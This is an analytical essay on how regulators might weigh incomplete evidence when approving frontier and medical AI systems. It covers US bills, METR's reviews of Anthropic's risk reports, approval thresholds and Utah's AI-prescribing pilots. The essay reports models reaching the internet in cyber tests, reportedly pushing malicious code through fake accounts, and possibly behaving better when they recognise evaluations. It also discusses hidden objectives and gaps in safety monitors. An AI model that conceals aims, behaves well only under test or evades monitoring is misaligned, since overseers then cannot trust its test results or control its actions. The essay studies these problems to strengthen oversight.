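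The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House wants American AI companies to succeed quickly, so an unfavourable test could be unwelcome there, though an informal reporting line is not evidence that anyone has changed a result. The centre could reduce the risk of political influence by setting its methods in advance and recording its findings before political staff see them.

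#### Does a release need approval?

No general rule in the United States or the EU requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. Section 3 of the executive order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance. This limits what agencies can do under the section, but Congress can still create a licence, and agencies keep the powers they already have.

It is less clear how voluntary this is in practice. In mid-2026 the government reportedly forced Anthropic to pull a version of Mythos and paused an OpenAI launch. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Companies don't need a permit to release a model, but after these two interventions they may not feel free to refuse the government access, since they can't be sure officials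 will let a release stand.

### Who would test under the federal proposals?

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give federal oversight a firmer legal basis. The proposals differ mainly in who examines the evidence and who can stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use licensed verification organisations. King writes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that these organisations would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk "when followed properly". Officials should treat whether the developer follows the framework as a separate question. Somebody must check that too, because even an excellent framework can fail if the developer doesn't follow it.

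*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report annually on whether the verification organisations remain independent of the AI industry. In an emergency involving imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activities.

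Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and are still seeking comments on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide use, and that outsiders should check their work. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the act, states could adopt stricter rules.

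Senators discussed a different approach in September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reports that it would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

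OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint would require testing before release but would not let the evaluator block a release.

| Proposal | Who examines the evidence | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed verification organisations | Commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
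| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside checkers | Federal government, if danger is serious and immediate |
| Senate draft, September | Commerce secretary, who could request proof from developers | Federal government, if a model is unsafe |
| OpenAI blueprint | Evaluator in a mandatory test | Not the evaluator |

Under the emergency powers in the two House proposals, the government would bear the burden of proving that a danger was imminent, often with evidence that only the developer had. The Senate draft could put more of the burden on developers, depending on whether the government could block a model simply because its developer had failed to supply convincing proof.

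OpenAI's proposal would still produce useful evidence, and a bad result might persuade customers or a court. But a developer would have less reason to improve a poor test record than if its launch depended on the result. The proposal also suits OpenAI, but it could still be right, because an evaluator with the power to veto a launch could delay a harmless model or become an easy target for political pressure.

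### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes more of its safety reasoning than any of these laws requires. METR, the research organisation that ran the productivity trials, has reviewed that reasoning several times in 2026. Its reviews are a good test of how much an outsider can check with a developer's cooperation but without legal powers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. It gave eight supporting claims, including that the models probably weren't concealing strong abilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that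 its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some models did misbehave. The report also contains a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review can catch errors but is hardly independent.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in October. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and did not investigate the underlying data themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

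Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. Limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance once a more capable model arrives. Good safeguards might carry over to the next model, though someone would have to test them again.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They can hold these views and still agree with the report's conclusion, just as a doctor may think a young patient probably doesn't have cancer even though the scan was too blurred to tell. The scan would have looked much the same with or without cancer, so it adds little to what the doctor already believed based on the patient's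 age.

An agency's decision would then depend on its standard of proof. If Anthropic had to show only that catastrophic risk was more likely low than not, METR's best guess would help the company's case. If Anthropic had to rule out misalignment with confidence, the same review would be a reason to refuse approval.

The public report also left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone get past it. But the omissions made the public version more reassuring than the full one. A regulator should ask for the unredacted report and, if it can't get it, ask an outsider who has read it whether the missing evidence strengthens or weakens the developer's case.

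#### More access, more redactions

METR has worked under quite different terms in each of its reviews.

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic withheld from readers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to over two dozen questions | Some passages of its own report |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Nothing from METR's review, but some examples from its own report |
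| November 2026, pace of AI research at Anthropic | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR judged in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked much more deeply into the company, examining how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help competitors.

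METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that evidence was withheld. But they can't redo the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

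In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But the extra access also led METR to a finding that a company might prefer not to announce, that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A warning threshold is useful only if a company recognises when it has reached it, so a regulator should have someone other than the company check the measurement.

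Outside review also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had overlooked, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes the final count more credible, but the first count was wrong even though Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents. An agency that receives a count like this should ask which records the company searched.

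### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better in a safety test because it can tell that it is being tested. In that case, a good result shows that the model can behave well, but not how it behaves outside tests.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. An unsafe model always passes if it recognises the test, and passes 10% of the time if it doesn't. The value of a single pass depends on how often the unsafe model recognises the test. The last column assumes that an agency initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

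| Unsafe model recognises the test | Unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 25% of the time | 32.5% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 50% of the time | 55% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 90% of the time | 91% | 1.04 | 51% |

Adding tests helps if each one gives the model a new chance to mistake it for real use. If an unsafe model behaves safely only when it recognises a test, and has an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, it would pass all 20 tests in a set about one time in a million. But if the tests share a feature that gives them away, a model that recognises one will recognise the rest.

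XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first explanation, but it acknowledges as a limitation in its own risk report that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

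A model's test scores may improve because its behaviour has improved or because it recognises that it is being tested, and the scores alone can't show which. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, though it may recognise a test without writing that down. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If the two match across many similar tasks, test recognition becomes a less likely explanation for the good scores.

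Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely than real ones. An agency should ask what the model had reason to believe, and whether that belief would have made the behaviour more or less likely, rather than assume that every test score is too favourable.

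### Can good behaviour rule out a hidden flaw?

Even a model that never recognised a test could have a flaw that the tests did not trigger. Developers sometimes want to claim that a model has no hidden aim that would make it behave badly in situations that were not tested. But a model with good aims and a model that behaves well only in familiar situations would both pass familiar tests. If they are equally likely to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of passes can distinguish them.

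Besides behavioural evidence, Anthropic's report draws on experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones, and experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial. These additions are useful if the sources of evidence would fail for different reasons. If the earlier models seemed safe only because they passed similar tests, experience with them adds less than independent evidence normally would.

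Researchers can also measure how well their methods work by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and set four teams to investigate it. The three teams that found the objective had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed had only a customer's access. One exercise can't give a reliable detection rate, and a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. But the result is a good reason for a regulator to ask for more access than a customer gets.

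Regulators in other fields also infer hidden properties from behaviour. Nobody can see directly whether a pilot is conscientious, so airlines rely on tests, references and experience when hiring. But regulators have seen over decades how pilots who pass those tests behave afterwards. They have very little experience of this kind with frontier models, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that matter. Behavioural evidence about models can become stronger as regulators learn which tests predict later conduct.

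A second objection is that the public needs protection from harmful acts, so a hidden aim that never affects behaviour is harmless. This is right, and it suggests asking developers for a narrower claim about behaviour. If a developer monitors 10,000 uses and finds no case of a certain dangerous act, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, by the same arithmetic as for road deaths, provided future uses are similar. If its monitor catches only half of such acts, the limit rises to 6 in 10,000. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring therefore affect more than one part of the safety argument.

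The narrower claim can also leave room for serious harm. Over a billion uses, a rate of 6 in 10,000 would mean 600,000 dangerous acts. The true rate might be zero, but 10,000 clean records could not show that. They are also weak evidence of how a model would behave in a rare situation unlike any of those uses, such as gaining control of a power grid. To assess that risk, an agency would need evidence about whether the model could do serious damage at all, and about what would stop it if it tried.

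## What should an agency decide when the evidence is incomplete?

An agency usually has to decide on an application before anyone can settle the doubts about the evidence. If it refuses, people go without any benefits the product would have brought. So it has to decide how confident it must be that a product is safe before approving it.

### A threshold for saying yes

Suppose a safe deployment would bring a benefit *B*, an unsafe one would do harm *H*, and refusal would leave things as they are. If *p* is the probability that the product is safe, permission brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The benefit is larger when

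*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. In the earlier testing example, a pass on a company's only test meets that threshold, with a 94% probability of safety, but a pass picked from ten tests falls short at 71%.

| Harm compared with benefit | Probability of safety needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
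| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 9,999 times as large | 99.99% |

The threshold falls if the agency can stop the harm early. Suppose the agency would withdraw an unsafe product after a tenth of the harm had happened. A harm that would have been nine times the benefit is then only 0.9 times the benefit, and the threshold drops from 90% to 47%. This works only if somebody is watching for the harm and the product can still be withdrawn.

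A large benefit lowers the threshold too. In 2019, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat made a similar calculation for drug trials, which normally allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring an ineffective drug. They calculated that regulators should accept a 24% to 28% chance for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

The formula compares approval with refusal, but an agency can often ask for another test instead. Suppose a product has a possible benefit of $10 million, a possible harm of $90 million and a 94% probability of safety. Immediate approval is worth about $4.1 million on average. If the agency first requires a second, independent test with the same pass rates, and approves only after a pass, the average rises to about $7.3 million. The second test is worth requiring if it costs less than about $3 million,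 including the cost of delay, even though the product had already cleared the threshold.

Catastrophes are much harder to fit into the formula. If a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the agency can accept about a 1% chance that the model is unsafe. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, it can accept only about 0.01%. Experts also disagree about the actual risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the risk from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

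A good track record may not help much either. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 28%.

An agency that can't estimate the probability of a disaster may still be able to limit the damage one would cause. For example, it could allow a model to write software but not to operate a power grid.

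### Who should lose when nobody knows?

Casper and colleagues object to the idea that governments should wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI, which is similar to the reason California's governor gave for vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. They argue that companies control much of the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court, so the evidence a government is waiting for may never be recorded.

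Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 possible process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

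This is a good argument for compulsory reporting but a weaker one for making companies prove safety before release, which is a substantive rule. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible" without estimating the cost. Process rules can be expensive. The post-Enron financial controls were largely process rules and cost far more than predicted, though a duty to register a model is much simpler.

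The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, one of the critique's main targets, called for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies and also supported incident reporting. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the ties don't make its argument wrong.

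#### The case for self-policing

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, also fears that licensing would protect established companies. A $5 million testing programme would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million half. Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits instead. His main example is Anthropic's Mythos model. Although no law required it to, Anthropic tested Mythos, found it dangerously good at hacking, held back the public release, and gave a small group of companies access so they could improve their defences.

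That example shows that a company can act responsibly on a danger it has looked for and found. The Claude break-ins described earlier are less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, says the first ones happened in April and that Anthropic found them in late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Until someone discovers an incident like this, the people harmed can't sue over it and it can't damage the company's reputation.

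Lyons's point about small companies still holds despite this objection. Regulators could partly address it by matching the evidence they require to the size of the deployment, so that a start-up with 200 users needs much less than a company with 200 million. That would not be safe for a model that a single user could use to do enormous damage.

KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that investors and founders welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. The approach would save them money, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it is safe.

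#### What drug delays cost

Critics of approval rules often cite research on drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new American drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress began requiring evidence of effectiveness in 1962. He estimated that patients lost much more from going without new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But the decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries, so the law was probably not the only cause.

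A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems afterwards, although FDA staff challenged some of the data.

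These findings are compatible. If an application sits in a queue for six months, patients wait and nobody learns anything, so hiring more reviewers is an obvious improvement. A six-month trial also makes patients wait, but it gives the agency evidence. An agency should try to eliminate time spent in queues before it cuts any time from trials.

Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious. Newspapers report the victims of a product that an agency approved, but seldom identify anyone who died waiting for one. Writing down an estimate of the harm from refusal makes that harm harder to ignore.

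On balance, the applicant should bear the burden of proof when it can produce the missing evidence much more cheaply than anyone else and a mistake would be hard to undo. When the potential harm is small and easy to reverse, the applicant should have to prove much less.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Staged authorisation lets an agency approve limited use of a system while the evidence is too weak for full approval. In the first stage, few people are exposed or a human checks every decision, which limits the possible harm. The results then help the agency decide whether to relax these restrictions.

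Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one product for a limited time, but the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency regulating that industry must agree. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. The last column below shows what the state could conclude, at 95% confidence, if physicians found no harmful prescriptions.

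| Patients | What the physician does | Harm rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Above 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Above 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

This seems reasonable for acne creams, since a bad choice usually causes skin irritation that clears up when the patient stops using the cream. But 500 patients would be far too few for a heart drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

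The stages also differ in when a physician can catch a mistake. In the first, a physician can stop it before it reaches the patient, in the second the physician can only correct it afterwards, and by the third most mistakes may go unseen for a while. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, two of them harmful, and a physician checked 50 of each week's prescriptions at random. The physician would take about ten weeks on average to find the first harmful one.

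An agency should also ask how the physician reviews the first 100. A busy doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first may simply agree with it. If the doctor decides before seeing it, agreement between the doctor and the AI is much better evidence.

#### Who judges the results?

Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers prescription renewals. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is sensible because thousands of correct renewals for one kind of drug could otherwise hide mistakes with another.

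Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Drawing up a treatment plan is a different task from renewing a prescription, so the figure is only indirect evidence for the pilot. Even a 99% match on renewals could be unimpressive. If physicians would renew 98 of every 100 prescriptions, a system that approved every renewal would match their decisions 98% of the time and miss both patients who needed a change.

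The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office in April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement late. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* says the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, and the office declined. Hooper Lundy also notes that comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions had put the reported incidents between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings are reassuring about the reported incidents, but they don't cover any incidents that went unnoticed.

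Neither the AI office nor physicians are neutral. The office's job includes fostering innovation, so it has a reason to want its pilots to succeed, and physicians could lose work to a service that charges $4 a renewal. After 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, the state said the board would have a larger role in vetting and oversight (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The pilots announced in October also have outside evaluators (Fox 13 Salt Lake City, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Outsiders would help most if they, rather than the company or the AI office, decided whether the results were good enough for the next stage.

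Utah's contract with Nolla has some useful terms. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lasts 12 months and bars Nolla from implying that the state endorses its product. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI. Nolla may give patient data to state-vetted auditors after removing anything that identifies individuals.

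### Britain's proposed learner licences

On 10 September 2026, a commission set up by the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, recommended staged authorisation for medical AI in general. It had taken evidence from more than 12,000 people. Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, compares the proposed licences to a learner driver's L-plates. A hospital could use a new system under close supervision and tight limits while the manufacturer gathered evidence from real patients. The manufacturer would get full authorisation only after showing that the system was safe in use, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

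A provisional licence would keep the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which is its main attraction. But unless the regulator sets in advance the test each product must pass, the licence could last for years. Hospitals would come to depend on the system, and the manufacturer would have as little reason to finish its studies as drug companies have after approval. A licence that ends on a fixed date would avoid this.

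### When staging fails

Staged authorisation depends on being able to return to an earlier stage. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and no agency can recall the copies. The agency therefore has to apply the threshold for full deployment to the first release of the weights. Private trials can still come before that release, but they won't show everything people will do with the model once it is public.

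A small trial will probably miss a rare harm. If an AI system seriously injures one patient in 100,000, a 500-patient pilot has only a 0.5% chance of including a case, but using the system on a million patients would seriously injure about ten. Similarly, a 12-month pilot will not reveal that a system misses cancers that take three years to become obvious.

Early users may also be unusually easy cases. Success with healthy young adults, for example, is weak evidence about older people who take six other medicines. The agency should treat each new group of users, and each switch to a substantially different model, as a new stage.

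### Conditions that produce better evidence

An agency that grants limited permission should make sure it learns more before the permission ends. The company should report both incidents and total use, because ten incidents in a thousand uses is a much worse record than ten in a million. It should also report near misses, which are more common than injuries and reveal problems sooner. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, a federal AI task force announced in October 2026 that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents.

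The agency should receive the underlying data automatically. Otherwise it depends on what a company chooses to show, as California did with Cruise. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes that hospitals using the same medical AI pool their results, which would help them spot a fault too rare to stand out in any one hospital. The institute, a think tank worried about the cost of regulation, also suggests that manufacturers periodically rerun the tests they used for approval. This is a cheap way to find out whether a product has changed, but it won't reveal a fault that the original tests missed.

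Putting an expiry date on a permit keeps the burden of proof on the company after the agency grants it. The company has to produce good evidence in time to renew the permit, so it gains nothing from slow or ambiguous studies. The agency should plan how to end use of the product safely if the permit isn't renewed, since patients may rely on it by then.

#### Penalties for misleading statements

Penalties should cover incomplete statements as well as false ones, since a company can mislead an agency with one true test result. They should also come with a duty to disclose. If a company risks a fine for a misleading safety report but may legally publish nothing, its lawyers will probably tell it to publish less.

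The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating AI companies for possible violations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that it has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in the investigation, which began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). News of the investigation came a day after companies signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

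The details are less certain because Curi's report relies on one unnamed person, who said that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. With those documents, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. But it has not publicly said that safety statements are its main target, and has not accused either company of breaking the law.

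If the FTC does pursue safety claims, it can apply the rule, as Brinsa explains it, that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises its AI agents as "isolated" without good evidence could therefore face FTC action, even if no agent has ever escaped. This gives companies a reason to test before they advertise, without a licensing system.

The rule has limits. The FTC still has to prove its case, and it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has also broken a specific rule or order. The FTC also plans to ask METR, an outside evaluator, for information, according to Brinsa. If evaluators' files become evidence against the companies they study, some companies may stop giving them access, which is another reason to make access compulsory.

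### A review procedure

An agency can put these checks in the following order:

1. Write down exactly what the applicant wants permission to do, and what will happen if the answer is no.
2. Separate the claims about need, benefit and safety, and check the need against public data.
3. Estimate the benefit and the harm, and set the threshold before looking at the safety results. If the size of the harm is disputed, calculate a threshold for each serious estimate.
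4. Ask for a list of every test, including failures and abandoned ones, with the logs. Where logs are missing, estimate how many attempts the applicant could have made.
5. Give the raw data to a reviewer whose job is to find what is wrong, and whom the applicant neither chose nor can dismiss.
6. Ask opponents for their data, funding and unfavourable results too.
7. Look for the widest permission whose threshold the evidence meets. This may be a supervised trial, or nothing.
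8. Attach an expiry date, reporting duties, access to data and a test for moving to the next stage.
9. Publish the reasons, and say what evidence would change the decision.

#### An invented application

Suppose a company called Wrenfield asks a state pharmacy board to let its AI approve medication orders overnight at 40 rural hospitals. None has a pharmacist at night, so non-urgent orders wait until morning. Wrenfield says that pharmacists are in short supply, that patients would get their medicine sooner, and that its AI caught 97% of dangerous orders in a test on old records.

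The board finds no real shortage of pharmacists, because remote pharmacists are available to work by video. Twenty-eight of the hospitals can afford them. For patients at the 12 that can't, the realistic alternative is still to wait until morning, so the board considers only those 12.

It estimates that in a year a safe system would prevent 20 serious injuries from delayed treatment, and an unsafe one would cause 80 by approving wrong drugs or doses. The threshold for full permission is therefore an 80% probability that the system is safe (80 ÷ (20 + 80)). Wrenfield then admits that it tested the system on records from ten hospitals but kept the logs for only one, where the system passed. If the pass rates are the same as in the earlier example, the probability that the system is safe is about 71%, which is too low for full permission.

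The board's reviewer finds that the test records included hardly any children, whose doses depend on their weight. A pharmacists' association objects that the AI would eliminate 300 jobs, but it reached that figure by assuming that every hospital in the state would adopt the system, and the 12 hospitals have no night pharmacists to replace. The board accepts the reviewer's point and gives the association's figure little weight.

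The agency refuses the application as written and offers a six-month trial for adult patients. Wrenfield must pay for remote pharmacists, who decide on each order before seeing the AI's answer. From the start, patients get their medicine sooner, and the AI's mistakes can't reach them.

The trial still has to be large enough to be useful. If one order in 100 is dangerous, 3,000 orders will contain about 30, and even if the AI catches all 30, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. So the board's auditor adds 300 dangerous orders for imaginary patients, written to look like the rest. If pharmacists typically miss 4% of such orders, the AI can miss up to five of the 300 and the board can still be 95% confident that it does better than they do. The board also counts how many safe orders the AI wrongly blocks, since those patients would go back to waiting until morning.

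If the AI passes, it may approve common, low-risk drugs by itself, and a pharmacist will review its decisions the next day. That permit will last a year. Wrenfield has to send the board every decision automatically and report any serious injury within 24 hours. A substantially new version of the AI must go back to the supervised trial, and the board can end the permit if Wrenfield hides a test result.

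The board publishes its reasons and tells Wrenfield what evidence would change the decision. If the nine missing logs turn up and nearly all of them show passes, the supervised trial can be shorter. If most show failures, Wrenfield should fix the system before anyone spends money on a trial.
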